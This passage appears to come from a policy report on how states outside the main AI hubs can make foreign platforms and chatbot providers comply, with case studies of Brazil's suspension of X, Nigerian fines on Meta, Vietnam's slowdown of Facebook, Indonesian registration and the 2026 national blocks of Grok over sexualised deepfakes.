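Regulators can start from existing tests. *LSR* (2026) provides a public set of harmful prompts in West African languages, matched with English ones. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) does something similar for seven Southeast Asian countries and has been used to test 20 models. Latin America seems to have no close equivalent. ML-Bench may be the closest to a legal test. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), it covers 14 languages and draws its standards from regional regulations.

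### Who can act on the results

Evidence of a breach is of little use to a regulator that has no power to act on it. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating models or verifying claims about them, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only six are in binding law. Two of those six set up institutions without requiring any evaluation, and another concerns AI in Brazil's courts. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment and only thirty allow for assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Most also name a kind of test without saying what would count as failing it, so a regulator could collect hundreds of bad answers and still be unable to prove a violation.

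Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Singapore has published some of the most detailed testing methods in the sample, but they are voluntary. Kenya's pending AI bill would create a commissioner with enforcement powers and let a regulator accredit outside auditors. Until the bill passes, Kenya can help test models but has no dedicated AI authority that can order a developer to fix one.

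Reports of real incidents can reveal failures that are too rare to show up in a test of a few hundred prompts, and a regulator can turn each report into new test prompts. But a regulator cannot calculate a breach rate from these reports, because nobody knows how many similar requests went well or how many failures users did not report.

Schwab and colleagues argue that for a reporting duty to work, the law must specify who receives the report, which events require one, how soon it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Of the 27 provisions they found on reporting serious incidents, 19 specify no consequence for failing to report. Chile, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa have no such provision. Brazil's courts must report serious problems with their own generative AI within 72 hours, but outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires AI providers to report serious incidents.

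Regulators can still collect complaints from the public, and some can use existing reporting systems for banks or data breaches. However, those systems only require reports of certain incidents. If a chatbot makes up a quote from a candidate, nobody would have to report it, because no personal data has leaked and no money has moved. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a body responsible for combining reports about different models, which makes it harder to notice when several chatbots fail in the same way.

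## Local representatives, registration and fines in platform regulation

A regulator with good evidence of a breach still has to make a foreign company respond. Governments developed most of their methods for this while dealing with social media companies, which posed the problem years before chatbots did, and some of those methods already apply to ChatGPT.

### From registration to restored service

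A state that goes all the way with a foreign platform takes roughly six steps:

1. It requires the company to register or to name a local representative, a person or office inside the country that can receive orders and answer for the company.
2. A court or regulator orders the company to do something, such as remove a post.
3. If the company ignores the order, the state fines it, often for each day of delay.
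4. If the company does not pay, the state takes the money from its local bank accounts or other local assets.
5. The state has telecom operators slow or block the service.
6. It restores the service when the company accepts its terms.

Registration is usually cheap, so it adds little to C, the cost of complying, in the formula for a company's choice. It can raise p, the probability of enforcement, by more, because a company with a local representative cannot claim that it never received an order. The representative may also face personal penalties, which gives a company a reason not to appoint one. Seizures and blocks raise L, the company's loss if the state acts. Vietnam has since added requirements for local representatives to its AI law, but the older cases all concern platforms.

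### Brazil's suspension of X

Brazil used all six steps against X, formerly Twitter, in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court had ordered X to suspend accounts that, according to the court, spread misinformation and took part in plots to harm federal agents. X's owner, Elon Musk, refused, and the company closed its Brazilian office. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a legal representative. When it did not, he suspended the service nationwide on 30 August, and a panel of judges upheld his decision on 2 September (Currence, 2024). According to PPC Land, the suspension was to last until X obeyed the court's orders, paid its fines and appointed a representative.

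The court also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite internet company that Musk controls. On 11 September Moraes ordered the transfer of R$18.35 million from those accounts to the treasury, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). Later that month he still required X to pay R$18.3 million in fines before it could return, so the transfer had apparently not settled the debt.

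X became reachable again in Brazil for a time during its suspension, after an update to its app. The telecoms regulator reported this to the court, which set a fine of R$5 million a day for the company, according to JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024). People who used technical tools to get around the suspension faced fines of R$50,000 a day.

By 21 September X had given in, blocking nine accounts and naming a representative. In early October it paid R$28.6 million (about $5.2 million), but it sent the money to the wrong bank account, which delayed the platform's return by a few days. Brasil de Fato reports that the attorney general's office then gave a favourable opinion, and Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after 39 days.

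X had 22 million users in Brazil, its largest market in Latin America, according to Fortune (2024). Blocking nine accounts, appointing a representative and paying $5.2 million was a small burden compared with losing that market, and X no longer had to guess p once the court had carried out its threat. X's actions are also unusually easy to attribute to the court, because they matched the conditions it had set. But most of the effect was at level 1. Blocking the accounts changed what users could read, which is closer to level 3, but X could return without changing how its software selects or recommends posts.

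The block on X also deprived Brazilians of a service that many of them valued. Some moved to rivals such as Threads and Bluesky, but neither attracted an audience close to the size of X's. The United States later retaliated against Brazil over its courts' orders to American platforms.

### Nigeria's ban on Twitter and fines on Meta

Nigeria blocked Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022, after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. The president appointed a seven-member committee to deal with the company. Under the terms for lifting the ban, published by BusinessDay, Twitter promised to set up a Nigerian legal entity in the first quarter of 2022, appoint a country representative and meet its tax obligations. It also agreed to enrol Nigeria in two portals for governments and police. According to the text printed by Peoples Gazette, one of these offered a direct channel to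 the company.

All of these are level 1 effects. Nigeria restored Twitter before the company was due to set up the local legal entity it had promised, whereas Brazil kept X offline until the company had paid its fines and named a local representative. If a company breaks its promises, a government that accepted them has to threaten a second ban, which would again cut off its own citizens.

In July 2024 Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, $220 million. ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million* lists sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation among the violations. The commission also ordered that WhatsApp show users an opt-in screen, approved in advance by the regulators, before sharing additional personal data with third parties. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, considered the order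 highly significant because a company of Meta's size might treat the fine as a "cost of doing business".

According to Techpoint Africa, Meta claimed that the fine could threaten its ability to keep operating in Nigeria. A tribunal rejected Meta's appeal in April 2025, after an investigation that Pulse Nigeria (2025) says lasted 38 months. It is unclear whether Meta has since paid the fine.

The state fared much worse in a second case. On 18 February 2025, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million and obey eight corrective directives. The case began with a petition accusing Meta of using people's data for targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram without their explicit consent, according to allAfrica's *$32.8 Million Fine Dispute*. Meta challenged the orders in court, and a judge entered a settlement as the court's judgment on 3 November.

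The terms of the deal were not public until Premium Times obtained the court papers and reported on them in *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta*. The commission had given up the whole fine. In return, according to Marketing Edge, Meta agreed to "use its best endeavours" to improve its data practices and to pay the commission's legal fees. The data protection lawyer Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse told Premium Times that setting aside the earlier orders had left Meta's commitments "with little additional force".

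The original fine was modest, at about 55 cents for each of the more than 60 million Nigerians affected by the alleged violations. L in the formula is what a company expects to lose after appeals and negotiation, which in this case was a legal bill. The settlement also left Nigeria without a precedent. Babalola, a Nigerian data protection lawyer, writes that many had expected a landmark African judgment. A court ruling could have clarified what the regulator can demand from other foreign companies, including those that sell chatbots.

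### Vietnam's slowdown of Facebook

Vietnam got more from Facebook in about two months, without a fine. Facebook's cache servers in the country, which store copies of popular content close to users so that it loads quickly, were offline from February to early April 2020. The Internet Society explains that requests then had to travel to servers abroad, which overloaded the international cables and slowed WhatsApp and Instagram as well as Facebook. State media blamed undersea cable maintenance.

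Two people at Facebook gave a different explanation in Reuters' *Facebook agreed to censor posts after Vietnam slowed traffic* (2020). They said state-owned telecom companies had taken the servers offline and that traffic recovered only after Facebook agreed to restrict far more "anti-state" posts for users in Vietnam. One said Facebook would not obey every request but "did commit to restricting significantly more content". Facebook said in a statement that it had acted to keep its services available to millions of Vietnamese. The Internet Society dates the increase in takedowns of anti-government posts to early April.

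This was a level 3 effect, and broader than the one Brazil obtained, because it covered a whole category of future posts instead of nine accounts. The attribution is also strong, because the restrictions applied to local users and Facebook said it imposed them because of the threat to its service. Slowing a service gives a government advantages over a formal block, since officials can deny it, adjust it from day to day and end it without announcing any terms.

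### Indonesian registration and ChatGPT

Indonesia has done the most to bring AI services under such rules. A 2020 ministerial regulation requires every private "electronic system operator", domestic or foreign, to register before serving Indonesians. Registration is free, and sanctions range from written warnings to blocking.

The ministry showed early on that it would block well-known companies. In the 2022 round, Google registered YouTube, Search, Maps and its app store, but Yahoo did not register and the ministry blocked it on 30 July, Antara News reported. The gaming store Steam had paid value-added tax (VAT) in Indonesia since 2020, but the ministry said registration was about more than tax.

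Indonesia's communications ministry was already monitoring ChatGPT in February 2023. Officials said they would ask OpenAI to register if it targeted the Indonesian market, according to Tempo's *Indonesian Kominfo Talks of ChatGPT and PSE Regulations* (2023). In November 2025, the ministry sent letters to 25 unregistered operators. VOI's *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia* lists OpenAI among them, for both the ChatGPT website and app, along with Cloudflare, Dropbox and Duolingo.

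It is unclear whether OpenAI then registered, but it did begin to deal with the ministry. On 9 June 2026 the ministry listed ChatGPT among 175 products and features whose operators had submitted self-assessments under its child-safety rules, according to Digital Policy Alert. This is a level 1 effect. OpenAI assessed itself, and the filing does not show that ChatGPT treats Indonesian children any differently.

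The case of the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity behind Wikipedia, shows how the ministry deals with an operator that delays registering. VOI's *Why Wikipedia is Threatened to be Blocked by Kemkomdigi* reports that Wikimedia asked for several extensions and then let a January 2026 deadline pass. On 25 February the ministry blocked only the address that people use to log in. In April Wikimedia told officials it had no representative in Indonesia, and on 15 April they gave it seven more days. The Star's *Wikimedia completes registration under threat of ban* (2026) reports that it had registered by the end of the month.

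The login block was clever because it hindered people with accounts while leaving the encyclopedia open to readers. A ministry could likewise block a chatbot's login page, which would lock out subscribers first. Indonesia went further with xAI's Grok, which it and Malaysia both blocked temporarily in 2026.

The ministry still has to press many operators to register. In July 2026, Sihombing reported in *Kemkomdigi Keluarkan Surat Peringatan untuk 22 PSE yang Belum Mendaftar* that 22 of 25 operators in another round had missed their deadline. The ministry wrote to a further 25 on 16 September, 23 of them Indonesian (Almira, *25 PSE Privat Terancam Diblokir jika Tak Daftar ke Komdigi, Apa Saja?*, 2026). Twelve days later, only seven were still unregistered, including the Canadian company Shopify (CNN Indonesia, *7 PSE Tak Kunjung Daftar, Komdigi Beri Tenggat Waktu Hingga 1 Oktober*, 2026). The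 faster response in September fits the general pattern that local businesses are easier to reach, though two rounds are not much evidence.

A company can also register without having any staff in the country. In September 2026 the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, complained that X had no office in Indonesia, which made it hard to check whether the company was protecting children. Current law does not explicitly require a local office, but Antara News' *Indonesia may require global digital platforms to open local offices* (2026) quotes her as saying that the government may have to require major platforms to open one.

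The ministry is also preparing larger fines. Foreign platforms that break the child-protection rules would owe up to 6 percent of their global revenue, according to Antara News' *Indonesia finalizes fines of up to 6% of global revenue* (2026), but in September the Finance Ministry still had to put the fines into a formal regulation. The eight main targets include YouTube, TikTok and Roblox, but not ChatGPT.

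A fine of 6 percent of global revenue may deter a foreign company less than its size suggests. If Indonesia supplied one-thousandth of a company's revenue, the fine would equal 60 years of Indonesian sales, and the company would leave the country rather than pay it. A company with no assets in Indonesia would only have to fear being blocked, however large the fine. The threat is much stronger against a company with a local subsidiary and money in Indonesian banks.

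### Malaysia's automatic licences

Malaysia began by requiring social media and messaging platforms with at least eight million users in the country to hold a licence from 1 January 2025. Platforms without one risked being blocked. Lim (2025) reported in *Malaysia wants Big Tech to get licensed as Asia Pacific cracks down* that Google and X had not applied at the start of that month. By July, WeChat, TikTok and Telegram had licences, those for Meta's platforms and YouTube were pending, and X maintained that it had too few users to need one (Malay Mail, 2025).

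Since 1 January 2026, the law has treated every such platform above the threshold as licensed, whether or not it applied. *MCMC's announcement*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, describes this as a way to capture large platforms that had not complied, regardless of whether they have a physical presence in Malaysia. The communications minister's list of licensed services, in The Star's *Major social media, messaging platforms now deemed licensed in Malaysia* (2026), includes Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube, Telegram and TikTok, but not X.

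Malaysia's automatic licence determines who the law covers, a matter of the power to prescribe. It adds little to the power to enforce, because a company can become a licensee without placing any staff or money in the country.

Malaysia's licensing rule also covers few AI services. Bernama's *Messaging, Social Media Platforms With 8 Million Users Deemed Licensed From 2026* confirms that the rule applies to messaging and social media. A chatbot built into WhatsApp might be covered through WhatsApp's licence, but a standalone service like ChatGPT seems to fall outside the rule however many Malaysians use it. The EU got around a similar gap in August 2026 by designating ChatGPT a very large online search engine under its platform law (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*). Malaysia would probably have to widen its categories to do the same.

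### From posts to model outputs

A takedown order covers accounts or posts that already exist. The Brazilian court could list nine accounts, X could block them within minutes, and anyone could check that it had. The hypothetical election law covers quotations that the chatbot might invent in future replies, which no court could list in advance. An order to block 40 forbidden requests would achieve very little, since users could reword them.

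Some platform orders govern future conduct, as Nigeria's opt-in screen shows. But the screen is a fixed feature, so a regulator can approve it once and then check it in the app. States also want some fixed features from chatbots, and those requirements should be about as easy to enforce.

| What the order covers | Platform example | Chatbot equivalent | How a regulator checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
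| A named item | Nine accounts on X | A shared conversation at a known address | Opens the address |
| A fixed feature | WhatsApp's opt-in screen | An age check or a warning label | Opens the app |
| A category of future content | "Anti-state" posts on Facebook | Refusing to invent quotations from candidates | Takes repeated samples |

Vietnam's demand to Facebook is the closest platform precedent for a rule on AI outputs, but officials there could identify a particular post and ask Facebook to restrict it. A chatbot's answer normally appears only to the person who asked for it, so when a regulator learns of it, there is no public post to take down.

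Brazil's fine of R$5 million a day worked because the court could count the days on which X was available. A regulator can't tell how many days a chatbot broke election law without testing it daily, so an enforceable order would have to include a test. The order might require the service to produce no invented quotations in response to 300 prompts chosen by the regulator, in each official language, and to pass again after every update. The fine would apply if the service failed the test.

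AI companies may also have less money in the country for a state to seize. Platforms sell advertising to local businesses, often through a local sales office, and a state can intercept those payments. A chatbot subscription may instead go straight from a customer's card to a company abroad. Few AI companies have a sister business like Starlink in the country, and seizing one company's money to pay another's debts invites a legal challenge.

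OpenAI's position in Indonesia shows that this can change quickly. In November 2025, the same month as the ministry's letter, the tax office appointed OpenAI to collect VAT on its Indonesian sales, according to the Directorate General of Taxes' *Pajak Digital Capai RP44,55 Triliun, OpenAI Ditunjuk Sebagai Pemungut PPN PMSE* (2025). VietnamPlus' *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services* reports that officials later removed OpenAI from the list without giving a reason, while adding another AI company, Perplexity. OpenAI also sells a ChatGPT plan through the mobile operator Telkomsel, from 50,000 rupiah (about $3), according to Marketing-Interactive's *Telkomsel, OpenAI launch SEA's first ChatGPT Go bundled plan in Indonesia*. If Telkomsel collects that money and owes OpenAI a share, an Indonesian court could in principle order Telkomsel to pay the state instead,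 and Telkomsel would have to obey, though the sums may be small.

Vietnam's method would be less effective against chatbots. Facebook's cache servers mattered because millions of people were loading the same pictures and videos. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so it gains little from stored copies. Text also needs so little capacity that a slow connection would annoy users less. Operators could still slow a chatbot's traffic until the chatbot became useless, but that would effectively be a block.

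### The censorship objection

Governments can use all of these tools to silence critics as effectively as to protect children. Vietnam used the slowdown against political speech, and Amnesty International (2021) describes what followed as a policy of "increased compliance" with the authorities' censorship demands. Human Rights Watch (2020) criticised both sides and warned that "other countries know how to get what they want from the company". Nigeria banned Twitter after it deleted a post by the president, and the ban ended with officials having a direct channel to the company.

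Even a routine registration rule can include a power to censor. Indonesia's rule requires registered operators to remove content "causing public unrest and disturbing public order", a category broad enough that it could include much journalism. The Wikimedia Foundation said that this provision "departs from international human rights norms", but it registered when the alternative was being blocked.

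Defenders of platform regulation reply that procedure separates the legitimate cases from the rest. Brazil's court issued orders against particular accounts and set conditions for ending the suspension, which a panel of judges reviewed within days. The $220 million case against Meta involved a long investigation and an appeal to a tribunal. Vietnam, by contrast, let the public believe a cable was under repair, so nobody could challenge an order or even be sure there was one.

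That reply is mostly right, but Brazil fits it imperfectly. One judge issued the orders, imposed the fines and decided when X had done enough. The orders suspended whole accounts, including any lawful posts, and suspending X cut off 22 million people to make the company act against nine accounts. A fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone using a technical workaround to read X is also hard to call narrow. Procedure does not make the tools more effective either, since the least accountable of the three governments obtained the broadest change.

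Narrow orders will be harder to write for chatbots than for platforms, because a rule on outputs has to describe a category. "Invented quotations from candidates" is a fairly precise category, but a filter built to catch them will also block some accurate summaries of what candidates have said. The author of a removed post usually notices and can complain, whereas a user whose chatbot declines to discuss a minister may assume it lacks the information. OpenAI has promised to tell users when a law has made ChatGPT leave something out, which would help unless the same law forbids the notice.

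## Blocking a chatbot until its developer makes changes

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. All three said they would restore access once Grok was safer, and they had done so by 1 February. This is the closest any case has come to testing whether countries outside the major AI hubs can change how a foreign AI product behaves.

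### Warnings and the first two blocks

Grok has its own website and app, and it also answers people inside X, Musk's social network. After xAI rolled out a photo-editing feature in December 2025, X users began replying to women's photos with requests to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) notes that making such a fake used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo, making the image in private and posting it somewhere else. On X, one public request did all of this. The paper cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people within weeks, some of them showing children.

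Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards and better moderation. X replied on 7 and 9 January. *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (Wong, 2026) reports that the replies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator rejected this because the risk came from the tool's design. A report also comes too late for the victim, since other people can already see the image.

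On 9 January X restricted image requests to paying subscribers. TechSpot reports that the restriction applied only to public replies to the Grok account. Free users could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its phone app, and xAI did not change the standalone Grok app.

Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, becoming the first country to do so. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of digital supervision, said initial findings showed that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photos of Indonesian residents (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The ministry summoned X to explain itself and present technical measures against misuse. The ministry acted under the 2020 regulation that it also uses to make foreign services register. Indonesia Window's *Indonesian government suspends access to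 Grok App* cites Article 9 as the basis, and Antara says the regulation gives the government broad authority to restrict platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content.

Malaysia followed on 11 January. X was not on the country's list of licensed platforms, but the regulator could rely on Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene and grossly offensive content. Two days later the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, also cited the Online Safety Act 2025 and said the government was considering legal action against X. Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our laws are sufficient; what matters is enforcement and compliance".

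### X's worldwide restriction and the third block

X announced much broader restrictions on 14 January. DW quotes X's safety team as saying that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying subscribers. FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* includes the word "globally" in the statement, so this restriction applied everywhere. X also said it would stop users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal. TechSpot names the United Kingdom as one of them.

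Hours later, the Philippines announced that it would block Grok too. Renato Paraiso, who ran the country's cybercrime centre, said X's pledge made no difference. "We cannot make decisions based on announcements," he said, according to The Manila Times' *PH plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026). The block took effect on 16 January. The Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, and the telecoms regulator granted its request within 24 hours. FEU Advocate reports that the department also cited the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) adds that officials had recorded no local cases and acted as a precaution.

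The Philippine order was probably the most open to legal challenge. In 2014 the country's Supreme Court struck down the clause of the Cybercrime Prevention Act that let the Justice Department block content without a court order. xAI does not appear to have challenged the order in court, and the block lasted only five days.

Governments elsewhere were acting in the same weeks, as this timeline shows.

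| Date in 2026 | Southeast Asia | Elsewhere | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 January | Malaysia sends its first notice (3rd) | French ministers report Grok to prosecutors (2nd); the British regulator Ofcom contacts X (5th) | |
| 7–9 January | Malaysia sends its second notice (8th) | Japan asks X for improvements (9th) | X replies to Malaysia (7th and 9th) and restricts some image requests to subscribers (9th) |
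| 10–11 January | Indonesia (10th) and Malaysia (11th) block Grok | | |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | | California opens an investigation | X restricts edits worldwide and new images where they are illegal |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | | |
| 21–23 January | The Philippines (21st) and Malaysia (23rd) restore access | 35 American state attorneys general write to xAI (23rd) | X and xAI give assurances to both countries |
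| 26 January | | The EU opens a formal investigation | |
| 1 February | Indonesia announces conditional restoration | | X has given Indonesia a written commitment |

### How the blocks worked

The three governments blocked Grok without needing access to xAI's computers. Malaysia's regulator ordered internet providers to restrict Grok on websites and mobile platforms, and the Philippine authorities acted through the telecoms regulator.

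When someone types grok.com into a browser, the browser first looks up the site's numerical address, usually in a directory that the internet provider runs. The provider can return the address of its own server instead, or refuse to carry traffic to the real one. BitPinas' *[Update] Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026) reports that customers of the operator Globe saw a security warning when they tried to open the site. The warning's certificate belonged to a Globe address beginning "forbiddenaccess", so the operator had evidently intercepted the request. Earlier, the telecoms regulator had providers block unregistered cryptocurrency exchanges in the same way.

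The version of Grok inside X was harder to block. Traffic to X is encrypted, so an operator can generally see that a phone is contacting X but not whether its owner is reading posts or asking Grok for a picture. To stop Grok's replies there, a government must either block all of X, as Brazil did in 2024, or persuade X to switch the feature off. Malaysia's minister said the restriction applied only to Grok, not to all of X. BitPinas reported that Grok was still available on X in the Philippines, but that people using X's phone app saw a "Connection Issue" notice when they tried the chatbot. The block may have varied by operator or device.

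This was a serious gap, because Grok had been posting the images publicly on X. Even if a government blocked grok.com completely, its citizens could still see, and perhaps request, the images that had prompted the block.

People could also get around the blocks fairly easily by routing their connection through another country, as many already do for work or to watch foreign television. It is unclear how many got around the blocks this way. Such a block mostly stops casual users, while a determined abuser is likely to look for a way around it.

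Leaving X online spared millions of people from losing a social network over one of its features, but it also weakened the threat. In the formula for a company's choice, L, the loss if the state acts, was only the earnings the company would lose from standalone Grok in that country during the block, plus some bad publicity.

### What the company promised

Malaysia's regulator and communications minister met representatives of X on 21 January. The next day Fahmi told Parliament that Grok could "no longer be misused to generate sexually explicit or obscene images and videos", according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). The regulator restored access on 23 January, by which time it had recorded 17 reports or complaints about Grok, including one it had filed itself. *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety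 measures* (Wong, 2026) attributes the decision to X's explanations and "initial confirmations", and reports that the regulator would keep monitoring the service.

The Philippines announced the broadest promise. AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that xAI had told the country it would modify Grok for the local market, with "total exclusion of pornographic content". Paraiso went further, saying the platform would "no longer allow any content manipulation", according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Taken literally, this would prevent users in the Philippines from making even harmless edits with Grok, such as brightening a photo.

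The department gave a more modest account in Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026), describing "tighter restrictions on prompts involving real individuals" and stronger enforcement of xAI's usage policies. Those sound much like the worldwide restrictions X had already announced. The department had also said on 19 January, three days into the block, that xAI had dealt with the immediate misuse.

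Indonesia waited the longest and obtained its commitment in writing. Marketing-Interactive's *Grok returns to Indonesia after brief regulatory pause* lists what X promised:

- stronger technical safeguards
- restricted access to certain features
- tighter internal policies and enforcement
- procedures for responding to incidents

Sabar called the commitment "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said the ministry would block Grok again if it found violations.

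The public knows these promises almost entirely through officials' summaries. None of the three governments appears to have published a full text, a list of the disabled features or the results of a test. The Philippines came closest to claiming a test. Its agencies said they had carried out a technical assessment, and Paraiso said "we checked the safeguards". But the department also said it had relied on information from xAI, and it gave no number of prompts, languages or failures. The earlier demand for "concrete, enforceable actions—not just assurances", quoted in Inquirer's *Firm behind chatbot Grok reaches out to DICT amid possible ban*, seems to have produced only assurances.

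Conditional restoration is still a sensible idea. A regulator that has just shown it can block a service in a day can credibly threaten to do so again, and it can restore access while it checks the company's claims. But the threat works only if the regulator looks for breaches and both sides know what counts as one. Malaysia asked for "effective safeguards", which could mean allowing one bad image in a hundred requests or one in a million. The Brazilian court had made clear what X had to do.

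### Who caused the change

X restricted image requests to subscribers the day before the first block, so no block caused that change. Malaysia's notices may have contributed to it, but *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) also mentions complaints from the EU, the United Kingdom, India and France. The Philippine block cannot have caused the worldwide restriction of 14 January, because it came afterwards.

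Indonesia and Malaysia have a better claim to have prompted changes. On 9 January, X's response to Malaysia relied on reporting tools. The two governments then blocked Grok, showing that others could do the same, and on 14 January X announced technical limits on the product. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) at the time thought governments were becoming less willing to let companies release a product first and fix it later.

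But the United Kingdom had at least as much leverage. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that X could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its qualifying global revenue and a court order blocking the site. X therefore risked losing its entire service in a rich market. California, where xAI had its headquarters, opened its investigation on the same day that X announced the restrictions. That was probably too late to explain all of the engineering work behind them, though it may have affected when X announced them. The EU opened its formal investigation almost two weeks later, so that investigation cannot have caused the restrictions, although European officials had complained earlier.

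The two blocks were therefore probably among several causes of the worldwide restriction, and no one can say how much they contributed. They could have mattered even if neither country was worth much to xAI on its own, since one worldwide filter could satisfy many governments. This also helps explain why the three countries got their assurances so quickly, since promising the Philippines or Indonesia a filter that X had already built took almost no extra work.

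Changes made only for the three countries would be much easier to attribute to the blocks, and the best candidate is the modification to Grok that xAI promised the Philippines. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of Grok's answers in the Philippines with its answers in a country that had not blocked it. Musk had also said Grok would "obey the laws of any given country", so X may already have planned local restrictions wherever it judged these images illegal.

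A local restriction would protect local people only from other local users. If Grok is blocked from undressing an Indonesian woman for someone in Jakarta, a user in another country can still make the request, and X will show the result in Jakarta. Sabar's complaint was about the misuse of Indonesian residents' photos, wherever the user might be. Only a worldwide change would solve that problem, and Indonesia had the least power to secure one.

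### Whether the change lasted

On 26 January, before Indonesia had restored access, CBS News reported that X and the standalone Grok app still let users digitally undress people without their consent.

Fontana and colleagues provide the best later measurement. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after all three countries had restored the service. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely cases of sexualised images of real people. One of the researchers checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041 conversations. The share falls to 2.94 percent without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The sexualised images appeared throughout the five weeks,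 and on one day their share rose slightly above 6 percent.

The sample behind the 3 percent figure contains only conversations in which Grok made an image. It leaves out requests that Grok refused, so the figure does not show how often Grok's safeguards failed. A strong filter that received many abusive requests could produce the same figure as a weak filter that received few. There is also no count by the same method from before 14 January, so the study cannot show how much the restrictions reduced the abuse, though the reduction may have been large. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok had produced as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the turn of the year, but Fontana and colleagues sampled conversations and did not estimate an hourly total.

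Their figures are also worldwide, so they do not show whether Grok behaved better in Malaysia than elsewhere. But unless Malaysians had a much stricter version than everyone else, Fahmi was wrong to tell Parliament that people could no longer misuse it.

Some of the remaining abuse would have been easy to reduce. The 1,526 cases came from only 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for 20.3 percent of the cases. A regulator that could identify those nine accounts could have given X an ordinary platform order to suspend them and checked within minutes whether it had complied. The nine users could have opened new accounts, but the suspensions would at least have slowed them down.

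In June, the technology magazine Wired found that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the links the magazine had found. Removing those links does not prevent new deepfakes. In the same week, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

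On 23 November the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) summarises their argument that the companies disregarded safety while building and releasing Grok, and so allowed harmful images to spread, including child abuse material. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) also accuses the operators of promoting X and Grok as safe. These allegations concern how the companies designed and marketed the product, and do not establish how Grok behaved in November. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have no power comparable to that of the American courts where the two states sued, which can compel xAI to hand over internal documents and can enforce a judgment against its assets.

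None of the three Asian governments seems to have blocked Grok again or fined xAI, despite their promises to keep watch. Malaysia does not appear to have brought the lawsuit it was considering. The regulators may have tested Grok and found no problems in their countries, or they may have stopped monitoring it. Without published tests, xAI's rivals, the victims and other governments cannot tell which.

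### The level of effect

The blocks had a clear level 2 effect, because they made standalone Grok unavailable for 22 days in Indonesia, 12 in Malaysia and five in the Philippines. The meetings and written commitments were level 1 effects. A level 3 effect is plausible, especially in the Philippines, but the evidence so far consists of statements by the company and by officials who had reason to present the episode as a success.

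The worldwide restriction is harder to assign to a level. It applied in every country, as a level 4 effect would, but X described it as a limit on what the Grok account would do on X. That suggests a filter around the model, which could probably still make the images. X could loosen or remove such a filter at any time without retraining the model. Indonesia and Malaysia can claim some credit for the restriction, but the Philippines cannot.

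Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, gave a more favourable reading in *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published on 19 January. Eight days later, RSIS published an adapted version, *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), which makes essentially the same argument. Because both pieces are by the same author, the second is not independent support for the first.

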